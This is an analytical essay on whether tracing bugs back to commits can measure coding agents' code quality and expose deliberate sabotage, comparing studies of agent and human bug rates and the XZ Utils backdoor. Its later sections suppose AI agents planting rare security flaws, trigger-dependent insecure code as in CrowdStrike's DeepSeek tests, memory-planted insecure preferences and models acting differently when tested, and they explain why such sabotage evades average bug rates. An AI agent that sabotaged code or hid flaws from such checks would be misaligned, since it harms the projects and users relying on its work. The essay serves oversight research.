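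Some projects would cost more. When the researchers removed all commit messages, the price per trace rose to $0.198 and the time to 61 seconds. They stopped testing AgenticSZZ after two of its first three cases hit resource limits under a budget of $5 per run. They also left out one project because three attempts to download its full history failed. But even at ten times the original price, 100,000 traces would cost $166,000.

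### What is scarce

The steps before and after the trace are the expensive ones. The first is to identify which commits are fixes. Khosravani and Mockus did this by searching commit messages for keywords, with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.82 on a sample of 288 commits. At that precision, about 9,000 of every 100,000 supposed fixes would repair nothing. Tracing those 9,000 would waste only $1,500, but each could lead to an accusation over a bug that never existed. The search would also miss 18% of the real fixes.

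AI may increase the number of bug fixes. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in BPF, the part of the Linux kernel that runs small programs inside the kernel. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* tells an AI assistant that finds a bug to also write a fix and add a "Fixes" line naming the commit that introduced the bug.

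If assistants follow that instruction, tracing becomes part of every repair. But the "Fixes" lines would become less useful as an oracle. Until now, they have mostly recorded what kernel developers believed. If models write them, testing a tracing method against them could partly measure whether one model agrees with another.

A reproducible failure is even more valuable, because a machine can use it to check the trace, so an investigator doesn't have to trust the tracing agent. In four ambiguous cases, Kondo and colleagues ran the affected code with the same input on different versions. It worked before the commit that triggered the bug, failed after it and worked again after the fix. The kernel's guidance says AI assistants should try to produce such a test for any bug that isn't trivial, and that maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". An old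 version may no longer build with today's tools, though, in which case the test can't run on it.

Where there is no test, a person has to read the code. If checking one trace takes 15 minutes, checking 100,000 takes 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. At $60 an hour, that is $1.5 million, 90 times the cost of the traces. Both the time and the wage are assumptions, but checking would still cost far more than tracing if either were several times lower.

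The error rate can be estimated from a random sample of traces. Checking 400 would take 100 hours and, if about 77% were correct, would give the precision to within about four percentage points. That is enough to tell whether the method is reliable overall, and separate samples for agents and people would show whether it makes more mistakes with one group. Someone would still have to read a particular commit before banning an agent over it.

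### Squashed commits

Agents also change the commit history that a trace has to search. The best documented change is the loss of authorship information when a project squashes a pull request, merging all its commits as one.

Suppose the agent in Priya's project had made eight commits on its branch and Tom had squashed them. Commit b71e04d9 would be missing from the main history, and `git blame` would attribute line 6 to a large commit called "Speed up log reading". The trace would still lead to the right piece of work, but the change to the bounds check would be one of many in that commit, and the author field might name the developer who started the agent.

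Khosravani and Mockus attribute the near-absence of Codex and Cursor from their commit counts to squashing, but this explanation is partly an inference. They found no bot account for Codex, and its commits may have had no recognisable signature even before the merge. The counts therefore don't show how much evidence squashing alone destroys.

An investigator can often recover some of that evidence from GitHub's record of the pull request, which normally keeps the branch name and the original commits. If the investigator can match a squashed commit to its pull request, they can look there for the signs that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used. Combining the commit history with pull request records should identify many more agents than either does alone. This won't help with projects that never used pull requests or have lost those records.

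Squashing can also make one agent look more careful than another. An agent that commits directly to the main branch and corrects a mistake ten minutes later leaves both a bug-introducing commit and a fix in the history. If another agent makes and corrects the same mistake on a separate branch, squashing removes both commits. Tracing would count one bug against the first agent and none against the second.

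There is some evidence that the share of fixes in an agent's work differs between pull requests and direct commits. Devin makes both, and Khosravani and Mockus sorted them by the type of change named in each title or message. Fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its direct commits. The two samples came from different sets of projects, so the type of project may explain part of the gap. Nobody has measured how many of those fixes repaired Devin's own recent mistakes.

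### Large commits, rewriting and repairs by agents

Agent commits also appear to be larger than human ones, though researchers have measured this only on a small scale. Khosravani and Mockus compared 41 commits by OpenHands with 58 by people in the same projects. The agent's commits added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for people's, and 34% of the agent's commits added more than 100 lines, compared with 24% of people's. The number of files per commit was about the same.

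How this affects tracing is conjecture. If a wrong trace lands on a random line of the project, a commit with 1.9 times as many lines will be wrongly blamed 1.9 times as often. Agents would then look worse per commit even if their code were no worse. Counting bugs per line as well as per commit would show whether size explains the difference. Large fixes cause a different problem, because a tool that traces every changed line will also trace lines unrelated to the bug.

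Frequent rewriting would do more damage to methods that rely on blame. If each line has a 2% chance per month of a harmless edit, `git blame` will still lead to the original commit for 78% of lines after a year. At 10% per month, it will do so for only 28%. Blame would fail most often for bugs that stay hidden for years, as many security flaws do. SZZ may therefore miss more causes in projects where agents regularly tidy whole files than it did in the Linux kernel, but this too is conjecture.

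Agents that repair other agents' code could make tracing harder or easier. If an agent rewrites a whole function to fix one line, it becomes the recorded author of every line, and the next bug found there may be attributed to it. When several agents have worked on the same function, the last one could be blamed for the others' bugs. But an agent can also write a detailed message for every fix, which would give a tracing agent more information.

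Researchers could measure several of these effects with existing data. They could take pull requests whose original commits are still on GitHub, run the same tracing method on the full and the squashed history, and count how often the traced author differs. Repeating this for projects with many agents and projects with few would show whether the way agents work causes these differences.

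## What tracing has found so far about agent-written code

Several research teams have used imperfect labels like these to compare agents' code with people's code after projects merge it. Studies that trace bugs back to commits mostly find agents' code no worse than people's, and some find it better. Studies that count later repairs tend to find it worse. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured harm.

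### Bugs traced back to commits

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used SZZ to compare merged pull requests by agents and by people in popular Python projects. They sampled equal numbers from each group for every project and period, for a total of 2,275 per group. They found fix commits by searching messages for words such as "bug" and "fail", then traced them with PyDriller's version of SZZ. PyDriller is a tool for analysing Git histories.

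The study divided each project's time using agents into four equal periods. In every period, a smaller share of ag
 pull requests than human ones contained a bug-introducing commit. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and even then it was negligible (a Cramér's V of 0.068, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

The agents' share also fell between the second and third parts. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that teams had become better at checking agents' work or that the agents had improved, but developers had also had less time to find bugs in the later requests. The shorter time doesn't bias the comparison with people, because their requests came from the same periods.

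PyDriller's mistakes could have hidden a real difference between agents and humans. As Mazloomzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, it had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67 on the oracle that Rosa and colleagues built from developers' statements. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 agent requests and 40 of 1,000 human requests introduced a bug. At that recall, PyDriller would find about 40 of the 60 agent requests and 27 of the 40 human ones. At that precision, it would also flag about 105 requests that hadn't introduced a bug. If these were split evenly between the two groups, the totals would be about 93 for agents and 79 for humans. Agents would then appear less than 20% worse than humans, when they were really 50% worse.

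Khosravani and Mockus covered far more code with a coarser method. For each bug fix by a person, they looked up the previous commit to the same file and checked whether an agent had written it. They then divided the share of fixes that directly followed an agent's commit by the agent's share of all commits in the project. A ratio of 1 would mean that agents' commits preceded fixes as often as chance would predict. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

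This method differs from SZZ because it never traces the lines that the fix changed. Khosravani and Mockus compared it with line-by-line blame on 357 pairs of fix and file, and the two methods agreed in 99% of cases on whether the earlier commit came from an agent or a person. This agreement is limited support for the method, because blame traced only 1.1% of the pairs, or about four, to an agent. Labeling every commit as a person's would have matched blame about as often.

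The ratios also leave out every bug that an agent fixed. Xia and Miller found that agents' commits accounted for close to half of the bug-fix changes to agent-written lines, and they suggest that agents tend to work in different parts of a project from people. If an agent worked only in its own files and fixed all its own bugs, its ratio would be zero however many bugs it introduced.

The strongest tracing result in agents' favour comes from *We blamed 112,000 commits to find out If AI-written code is buggier*, an analysis that swatiahuja posted in June 2026. It applies SZZ to 112,382 commits in 28 public projects and compares agents with people in the same project, adjusting for lines added, lines deleted and files touched. An odds ratio below 1 means that an agent's commit had lower odds of introducing a bug than a human commit of similar size. The ratio was 0.57 (95% confidence interval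 0.42 to 0.76) for agents that a developer steers, such as Claude Code, and 0.75 (0.43 to 0.95) for agents that work almost unattended, such as Devin.

Such results could arise because the basic version of SZZ used in this analysis never traces a bug to a commit that is itself a fix, and agents make many fixes. In Khosravani and Mockus's data, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits had bug-fix words in their messages, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. If both groups introduced a bug in 5% of their commits, fixes and non-fixes alike, each would cause 50 bugs per 1,000 commits, but SZZ could trace only 22 of Claude Code's and 29 of the humans'. Claude Code would then look nearly a quarter less buggy, despite introducing bugs at the same rate.

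swatiahuja recognised this bias, repeated every analysis with a stricter variant, and discounts any result that appears only in the lenient one. That check is essential for the 0.75, because the exemption alone could produce a ratio of that size if unattended agents fix bugs as often as Claude Code does. It would be harder to explain the 0.57 this way.

### Reverts

A revert is easier to detect than a bug-introducing commit, because Git normally writes a standard message when a developer undoes a change. Kraishan followed merged pull requests for 90 days and compared each agent with people:

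| Author | Reverted within 90 days | Odds compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| People | 11.5% | |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 1.10 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 1.31 |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people, in opposite directions. An average over all agents would mostly reflect Codex, which accounted for about three-quarters of the merged agent requests in the comparison.

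The percentages overstate how often projects undid these requests. Kraishan counted a request as reverted if a later commit with a revert-style message touched the request's most-changed file. That commit might have undone someone else's change to the file, so requests that touched frequently changed files were more likely to count as reverted.

The projects differed too. Kraishan took the human requests from 810 projects that also had agent requests, but the revert comparison includes agent requests from other projects. It covers 23,248 merged agent requests, while the 810 shared projects had only 9,750 agent requests in total, merged or not, so at least 58% of the agent requests came from projects that contributed no human ones. If Codex users tend to work on quieter projects, where fewer people touch each file, Codex's revert rate would be low for that reason alone.

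Khosravani and Mockus counted reverts of commits instead of pull requests and compared agents with people in the same projects. Their rates are much lower:

| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | Human commits reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

OpenHands did worse than people on this measure, and the other two agents did better. The researchers suggest that OpenHands may have a higher rate because people often use it in new projects, where they experiment more.

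Neither set of figures measures bugs directly. A team may revert sound code because its plans changed, and it can fix a serious bug without reverting anything. Priya's fix in the invented project restored half a line, so a count of reverts would have missed the agent's mistake.

### Later changes to the same lines

Xia and Miller tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects where agents had been active for at least three months. They followed each line from its merge until a later commit changed or removed it, or until their data ended in May 2026. They also classified the later commits by purpose. Their main measure, the hazard ratio, compares how quickly later commits change two groups' lines. A value above 1 means agents' lines change sooner.

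Across changes of every kind, the study found no clear difference between the rates at which agents' and people's lines were changed (the ratio was 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.45). But corrective commits, which fix bugs or security flaws or revert earlier work, changed agents' lines at a 46% higher rate than people's. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

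This is the most direct evidence that agents' code needs more repair, because it includes fixes by both agents and people and compares lines within the same project. But the confidence interval for the 46% runs from 2% to 108%, so the real difference could be tiny or more than twofold. Bug fixes can also change lines that were not faulty. If agents' fixes are larger than people's, as their commits generally seem to be, each bug an agent fixes will add more lines to the count of corrected lines. This could inflate the gap, because agents make about half of the fixes to their own code.

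Xia and Miller also asked whether repairs become more common as agents write more of a project. When the agents' share of the code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a repair were about 8% higher. For commits by people alone, the odds were nearly 9% higher, so people were doing some of the extra repair work.

The study also found that agents' lines changed more often, relative to people's, in projects with a larger share of unreviewed merges. The relative rate was about 6% higher for each additional ten percentage points of merges that were unreviewed. The rate counts changes of every kind, including new features, so this link does not show that review would have prevented bugs. The link was only just statistically significant, and the six project characteristics Xia and Miller tested explained, in total, just 6% of the variation between projects.

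*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) used a similar method and found that agents' code lasted at least as long as people's. The study followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. With each pull request weighted equally, the hazard ratio for agents' code relative to people's was 0.83 (interval 0.75 to 0.93). The advantage came mainly from Copilot (0.75) and Codex (0.69), while Devin was close to the human level (0.96).

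Rahman and colleagues also classified the commits that changed these lines, using keywords and without checking the results by hand. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' lines and 32.5% of those that changed people's lines. The difference is in the same direction as Xia and Miller's result, but it was not statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues warn against reading these shares as defect rates.

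Two other studies found agents' code less stable than people's. Rahman and colleagues report that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found fixes within 30 days for 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of people's. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) compared about 110,000 pull requests by five agents and by people, and found more later changes to the agents' code. According to Rahman and colleagues, the study tracked the first commit of each request for up to three weeks, and human commits more often survived unchanged, though the effects were small.

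A large commit is less likely than a small one to survive without any change. In Khosravani and Mockus's small sample, the median human commit had 28 lines and the median OpenHands commit had 52. If each line had a 1% chance of changing, independently of the others, the 28-line commit would have a 75% chance of surviving intact and the 52-line commit would have a 59% chance. Size alone would then make the agent's code look less stable.

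### Security weaknesses

Two of the studies also searched the code for security weaknesses and reached opposite conclusions. Xia and Miller ran Semgrep, a program that looks for known insecure patterns, on the files before and after each commit. Agents introduced 1.14 times as many findings per line of source code as people did, and 1.51 times as many of the most severe findings. A second program, which checks for outside packages with known vulnerabilities, gave ratios of 1.10 for all findings and 1.15 for serious ones.

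Kraishan used text patterns to look for eight types of weakness, such as a password written into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. The share was 2.5% for Codex but 9.5% for Claude Code. Claude Code's median pull request was nearly ten times as long as the median human one, so it had more room for a match. Per line, each agent's rate differed negligibly from people's.

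The two studies probably describe different agents. Codex opened 59% of the agent pull requests in Kraishan's security analysis, whereas Xia and Miller identified agents by commit author and signature, which almost never reveal Codex. The studies also searched automatically for different patterns, and neither showed that anyone could exploit the code. Searching for insecure patterns is also unlikely to reveal a missing access check, one of the flaws that Chromium OS reviewers overlooked most often.

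### One history, opposite answers

Whether an agent's code looks buggier than developers' code can depend on the measure, as a hypothetical project shows. In one year, an agent and the project's developers each merge 100 pull requests. The agent's requests contain 400 commits and 20,000 added lines, and the developers' contain 200 commits and 5,000 added lines. Years later, after every bug has been found, 12 of the agent's requests and 8 of the developers' turn out to have introduced one bug each.

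| Measure | Agent | Developers | Who looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that introduced a bug | 12% | 8% | Agent |
| Commits that introduced a bug | 3% | 4% | Developers |
| Bugs per 1,000 added lines | 0.6 | 1.6 | Developers |
| Added lines that a bug fix later changed | 4.0% | 2.7% | Agent |
| Bugs that somebody fixed within 30 days | 3 | 4 | Developers |
| Bugs that a person fixed | 6 | 8 | Developers |
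| Bugs left after exempting fixes from blame | 5 | 6 | Developers |
| Requests that the project reverted | 2 | 4 | Developers |

All eight rows describe the same code, and none contains a tracing error. The agent looks better per commit because it splits its work into more commits, and better per line because it writes more lines for each task. In the row that covers only bugs a person fixed, it looks better because it fixed half of its own bugs itself.

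The right row depends on the decision. A manager choosing who should do the next task needs the first row, because the team will have to deal with all the resulting code, including any that is unnecessary. A reviewer deciding how closely to read a given diff would learn more from the rate per line. All eight rows have the same weakness for someone looking for a dangerous agent, because each counts a spelling mistake in a menu as one bug and a flaw that exposes the customer database as one bug too.

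### Size and weighting

In real use, coding agents seem to write larger changes than humans do. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that AI-assisted commits were 36% less likely than human ones to add only one to five lines, and almost twice as likely to be among the largest.

Adjusting for size, as swatiahuja does, is reasonable if agents write more code because they receive larger tasks. But if an agent writes 200 lines where a person would have written 50, the adjustment is misleading. It compares the agent with a person who also wrote 200 lines, so bugs in the unnecessary 150 lines don't count against the agent. Commit histories alone don't show whether agents receive larger tasks or write more code than their tasks need.

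Kraishan measured later maintenance by dividing the number of later commits to a request's most-changed file by the number of lines in the whole request. The median was 0.5 commits per 100 lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but Kraishan found only a negligible difference before dividing by size. Dividing by size makes larger requests score better even when their files need just as many changes. Five later commits count as 10 per 100 lines for a 50-line request, but as 1 per 100 lines for a 500-line request.

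Studies of lines face a related choice, because a few huge requests can contain most of the code. Rahman and colleagues give the example of 100 human requests, one of which adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, and nobody ever changes them. The share of human code that changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every request does.

The agents' hazard ratio was 0.83 when each request had equal weight, but counting every line equally raised it to 0.91, which was no longer statistically significant. Weighting requests equally is better for describing a typical contribution, but it gives little weight to the rare, very large changes that could do the most damage.

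### How long the researchers waited

In Rahman and colleagues' data, later commits changed agents' and people's lines at about the same rate in the first 14 days, with a hazard ratio of 1.01. After that, they changed agents' lines at a lower rate than people's, with a ratio of 0.85 up to day 90 and 0.65 from then on. The result therefore depends on how long a study follows the code. Some of the later difference may reflect when the projects merged the code, because Copilot and Codex pull requests tended to be more recent than human ones.

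Xia and Miller's raw figures are also misleading. By the end of their study, 75.8% of agents' lines had survived unchanged, compared with 65.6% of people's, but agents' lines tended to be newer and so had had less time to be changed. The analysis that allowed for age and compared lines within the same project gave the ratio of 1.11, meaning that agents' lines were slightly more likely to be changed.

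Even their study lasted only 13 months. The vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues examined survived for about four years on average, so these comparisons mainly cover bugs that developers notice quickly. If agents make fewer obvious mistakes but more subtle ones, they will look better in a short study than they really are.

Code can also survive because people are afraid to change it or don't bother to. Rahman and colleagues found that 35.6% of the lines written by Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were in test files, compared with 24.1% of the lines written by people, and that lines in test files went unchanged longer than other lines. After they adjusted for whether lines were in test files and for each file's recent history, the overall hazard ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.88.

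### Different tasks and different agents

None of these studies assigned tasks at random. Developers choose what to give an agent, and they may keep for themselves the work they consider dangerous or hard to explain. A low bug rate could reflect the developers' judgement about which tasks to delegate as much as the agent's ability.

Rahman and colleagues tested part of this explanation by comparing requests of the same type, such as bug fixes or new features, within the same project. Agents' lines still went longer before being changed, with a hazard ratio of 0.87. But tasks labeled "fix" can range from correcting a date format to repairing a fault that appears only when two parts of the program run at once.

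The mix of tasks agents work on also complicates any measure based on how many fixes a project makes. In 18 of 20 projects that Khosravani and Mockus examined, the share of commits that were bug fixes rose after Claude Code arrived, by a median of 9.9 percentage points. The projects may have had more bugs, or Claude Code may have been fixing old ones, so the rise could reflect badly or well on the agent.

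The word "agent" also covers different products and versions. In Rahman and colleagues' data, Devin's hazard ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.61 when they considered only requests merged from mid-May 2025 onwards. Devin may have improved, but only 133 of its requests remained, and the human requests in the comparison had changed too. Kraishan's data end in July 2025 and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' in November 2025. Xia and Miller's data run until May 2026 but combine a year of models into one average. A company choosing an agent in December 2026 can learn more from these studies' methods than from their rankings.

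All the comparisons also count unmarked agent code as human, which usually makes the two groups look more alike. Conversely, the agent group includes some human work. Rahman and colleagues checked a random sample of agent requests and found that the agent had made substantive changes in 87% of those that belonged in their study. The rest were either human work labeled as an agent's or too unclear to judge. Excluding them barely changed the main result.

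### What the averages show about flawed code

The main estimates of bugs and repairs in agents' merged code range from about half to one and a half times the human rate. This range excludes Khosravani and Mockus's ratios, which leave out the bugs that agents fixed. Overall, the studies do not support the idea that agents' merged code is many times as faulty as people's. The choice of agent, project and measure can change a result as much as whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

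The evidence that agents' code needs somewhat more repair is stronger than the SZZ results alone suggest. Xia and Miller counted repairs made by anyone, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a gap in the same direction using a different unit of measurement and a much shorter follow-up period. The SZZ studies used tools that miss many bugs, and in at least one of them the basic method could miss a disproportionate number of the agents' bugs. But none of these studies weighted bugs by the damage they did, so even if agents' code needs modestly more repair, it may not cause serious failures more often than people's code does.

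These results describe only code that projects accepted. If reviewers reject more of an agent's bad work than of people's, the agent's merged code can look as good as people's even though its proposals were worse. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimated that projects merge 84% of Claude Code's pull requests but only 43% of Devin's, so Devin's merged code was selected much more heavily.

None of the studies looked for sabotage. They did not investigate why an agent had introduced a bug, or whether its bugs clustered in places useful to an attacker. Rare sabotage is also hard to notice in an average bug rate. If an agent introduces ordinary bugs in 4% of its commits and plants a flaw in one more commit per 1,000, its total rate rises to only 4.1%, even if tracing finds every planted flaw. If nobody finds the planted flaw, the studies of individual lines will count the flawed code as unusually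 durable.

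## Telling sabotage from ordinary error

The fifth premise of the argument for tracing is that sabotage leaves a pattern that ordinary error does not. The simplest such pattern would be a higher bug rate. Suppose 10% of commits introduce a bug by mistake, and one agent also sabotages one commit in 1,000. If the sabotaged commits would otherwise have had no bugs, the agent's bug rate rises from 10% to 10.1%.

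### How many commits a comparison needs

An investigator could compare the agent's commits with an equal number from a source that makes just as many mistakes but never sabotages anything. The number needed depends on two conventional choices. At a significance level of 5%, the test wrongly reports a difference in 5% of comparisons between groups that do not differ. With a power of 80%, it detects a real difference of the expected size four times out of five. If p₁ and p₂ are the two bug rates, the number of commits needed in each group is about

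n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. For rates of 10% and 10.1%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0908) ÷ 0.001², or about 1.4 million commits per group.

This assumes that the investigator knows exactly which commits introduced a bug. Tracing makes two kinds of error, which statisticians describe by sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of sound commits that the method leaves alone. The measured bug rate is then

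measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The measured difference between the two groups' rates equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Labeling errors therefore shrink the measured difference, and the number of commits needed, n, rises quickly because its formula divides by the square of that difference.

On the Linux sample that Risse and Böhme used, the original SZZ had a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.60. If 100 of 1,000 commits introduce a bug, SZZ finds 60 of them and wrongly flags about 62 of the other 900, a specificity of about 0.93. These errors shrink the measured difference from 0.1 percentage points to 0.053, and detecting it takes about 6 million commits in each group. With SZZ-Agent's precision of 0.78 and recall of 0.76, each group would need about 2.6 million. These conversions are rough because the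 published scores are averages over fixes, not commits.

The comparison becomes much easier if the investigator counts only severe flaws, such as those that let an outsider take control of a machine. Suppose that ordinary mistakes put a severe flaw in 0.1% of commits and that all the agent's sabotage consists of severe flaws. Sabotage then doubles the agent's rate to 0.2%. The absolute difference is the same as before, but far fewer ordinary bugs obscure it, so about 23,500 commits per group are enough. An investigator would expect about 24 severe flaws in the honest group and 47 in the agent's.

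| What the investigator counts | Labels | True rates | Measured rates | Commits per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | Perfect | 10% and 10.1% | 10% and 10.1% | 1.4 million |
| All bugs | SZZ-Agent | 10% and 10.1% | 9.76% and 9.83% | 2.6 million |
| All bugs | Original SZZ | 10% and 10.1% | 12.30% and 12.35% | 6 million |
| Severe flaws | Perfect | 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
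| Severe flaws | Original SZZ | 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.12% and 0.18% | 66,000 |

The last row assumes that SZZ has the same precision and recall for severe flaws as for other bugs. Tracing only the fixes for severe flaws produces fewer wrong traces, which raises specificity to about 0.9994.

A comparison of severe flaws is feasible, since Khosravani and Mockus had already found 850,157 Claude Code commits by October 2025. But the calculation assumes that developers have found and fixed every flaw, which takes years. It also treats commits as independent, although commits to one project share its code, tests and reviewers. If each project contributes 1,000 commits to only one of the two groups, even a correlation of 0.01 between commits in the same project multiplies the number of commits needed by about 11. Comparing both groups within the same projects mostly avoids this problem.

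More data can't correct an error that affects the two groups differently. Suppose SZZ wrongly flags 7.2% of the agent's sound commits and 7.0% of everyone else's, perhaps because the agent's commits are larger. That alone adds 0.18 percentage points to the agent's measured rate, more than three times what the sabotage adds. With 6 million commits per group, the investigator would almost certainly find a difference, but most of it would come from SZZ's errors, not sabotage. Even if the difference were real, the investigator couldn't determine its cause from the rate alone, since a slightly careless agent could also have a rate of 10.1%.

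### What one traced commit can prove

An investigator often has only one traced commit and wants to know whether it was sabotage. In the example, 1,000 of the agent's commits contain about 100 ordinary bugs and one act of sabotage. If someone confirms that the traced commit introduced a bug, and both kinds of bug are equally likely to be discovered, the probability of sabotage is 1 in 101, or about 1%. Without that confirmation, the probability is lower. With its error rates, the original SZZ would flag about 124 of the 1,000 commits, and on average 0.6 of those would be sabotage, so the probability is about 0.5%.

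Further evidence can raise the probability. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears with sabotage than with an ordinary mistake. Suppose that 80% of sabotage is in security-critical code, compared with 5% of ordinary bugs. Finding the bug there has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises the odds of sabotage from 1:100 to 16:100, a probability of 14%. Suppose the commit message is also misleading, and that such messages accompany 50% of sabotage and 10% of ordinary bugs. The odds then rise fivefold to 80:100, a probability of 44%.

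Two fairly strong clues therefore still leave an innocent mistake more likely than sabotage. A 95% probability of sabotage would require a combined likelihood ratio of 1,900. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent. If messages about security code are often vague, for instance because developers avoid advertising a flaw, the second clue adds less than it seems.

The starting odds matter as much as the clues. In the example, a saboteur agent commits one act of sabotage for every ordinary mistake among severe flaws, so a confirmed severe flaw from an agent known to be a saboteur has a 50% chance of being sabotage. If only one agent in 100 sabotages at this rate and the investigator doesn't know which, the probability for a severe flaw from a randomly chosen agent falls to about 1%.

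### Patterns and their innocent explanations

A pattern across many commits can have a much larger likelihood ratio than any feature of a single commit. Suppose 5% of an agent's commits touch login or encryption code, but 12 of its 40 traced bugs are in that code. If bugs were spread evenly over its commits, the expected number of bugs there would be two, and the chance of 12 or more would be less than one in a million.

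That rules out coincidence but not every innocent cause. Security code may be harder to write. Developers and outside researchers also search it more thoroughly, so they find a larger share of its flaws. The agent may also have copied existing weaknesses, as agents did in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, so many old flaws in a project's login code could produce the same concentration. The investigator should therefore compare the agent's bugs with those that other agents and people introduced in the same files, and check whether older code nearby has the same weakness.

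A flaw that depends on the topic of the work looks more suspicious, because the topic shouldn't affect whether a password is safe. The best-known example comes from CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1, described in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The researchers took 50 programming tasks and added descriptions of the client, such as "run by the Falun Gong", a religious movement that the Chinese government bans. They sent each task in 121 settings, five times per setting, for a total of 30,250 answers per model. A second language model graded the security of the answers. In a sample of 85, it agreed with a human 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

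The highest rate that CrowdStrike quotes, 27.2% for an industrial control system in Tibet, comes from one of these settings. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked particularly bad results, and the arithmetic gives this some support. Each setting has 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the normal rate of 19%. In a single planned comparison of two such groups, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But 120 comparisons with the normal rate would produce about six "significant" results at the 5% level even if no description had any effect.

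Random errors would not be more common for politically sensitive topics, however, and CrowdStrike reports significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. The researchers also asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The model built one with password storage and an administrator's panel but no working login, so anyone could open the panel. Repeated attempts always had severe flaws, while a website for a football fan club had milder ones. The effect is probably real, although its size is uncertain. But it may be an unintended side effect, as CrowdStrike suspects, of political training that taught the model to associate these groups with negative things in general.

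Differences between users have innocent explanations too. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models wrote vulnerable code more often as requests became less clear, complete and consistent, so a customer who writes hasty requests will receive vulnerable code more often than a careful one. *The Language of Security* found that removing a single grammatical element from a request can also affect the code. Stored preferences are another possible cause, since some assistants remember them for each user. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes requests for which ChatGPT and Gemini wrote secure code until the researchers planted an insecure preference in the assistant's memory. To an outsider, the result would look as if the assistant had singled out one user.

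The same flaw may also recur in many projects that use one model, because copies of the model share their training and can give the same wrong answer to the same problem. A hundred such answers may be little more informative than one, whereas hundreds of programmers who don't know each other would rarely make an identical mistake in the same month. Even competing models can share a mistake. In the Foresight-SWE benchmark, all eleven models overlooked the same problem with data that a program could read only once.

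A recurring flaw is more suspicious if it contains something that only an attacker would need, such as the same secret password in unrelated programs. General carelessness also doesn't easily explain why an agent would write a check correctly almost everywhere but leave it out whenever the code will run at one company.

Such patterns are most useful for suggesting experiments. An investigator who can still run the model can give it the same repository and request many times, changing only the suspected trigger, and compare the results. This removes differences in tasks, users and surrounding code. Detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% would take about 410 runs of each version, far fewer than the millions of commits needed to notice rare sabotage in a bug rate. The experiment would show what triggers the flaw but not why, and a model that detected the test might behave differently.

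### Re-reading one contributor's work in XZ Utils

Investigators often examine a contributor's past commits only after something else has made them suspicious. The clearest case is the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools whose library, liblzma, is part of many Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and hid the backdoor in liblzma.

Freund found the xz backdoor by investigating unusual symptoms, which led first to liblzma and then to the backdoor, rather than by tracing a bug. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reports that logins through ssh, a program for connecting to remote computers, were using a lot of processor time, and that a tool that checks how programs use memory was showing errors. In Freund's demonstration, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without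 it. The backdoor had not yet spread widely when Freund found it.

SZZ would have been little help in detecting the backdoor, because there was no fix commit to trace until after the discovery. The code that activated the backdoor was never committed to the Git repository, so `git blame` can't attribute it. It was only in the release archives from which Linux distributions build the program. The rest was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files, and `git blame` can identify who added them.

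Lasse Collin, the project's original maintainer, then re-read Jia Tan's commits one by one. Tukaani, the home of the XZ project, published his review notes in May 2024, and they cover commits going back to December 2022. Collin marked most of the commits "OK" and found several ordinary bugs, including a memory leak in a test and a copying error in code that identifies the compiler. One small mistake from January 2023 had gone unnoticed until November. The first commit Collin identifies as preparation for the backdoor dates from January 2024, after more than a year of mostly sound work. Writing as Larhzu (2024) in *xz backdoor*, Collin explains that removing the malicious files from the history would have meant dropping eight commits.

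A bug rate calculated from this history would mostly have measured Jia Tan's honest mistakes. It would have given no warning before January 2024, and the eight commits would hardly have changed the rate after that.

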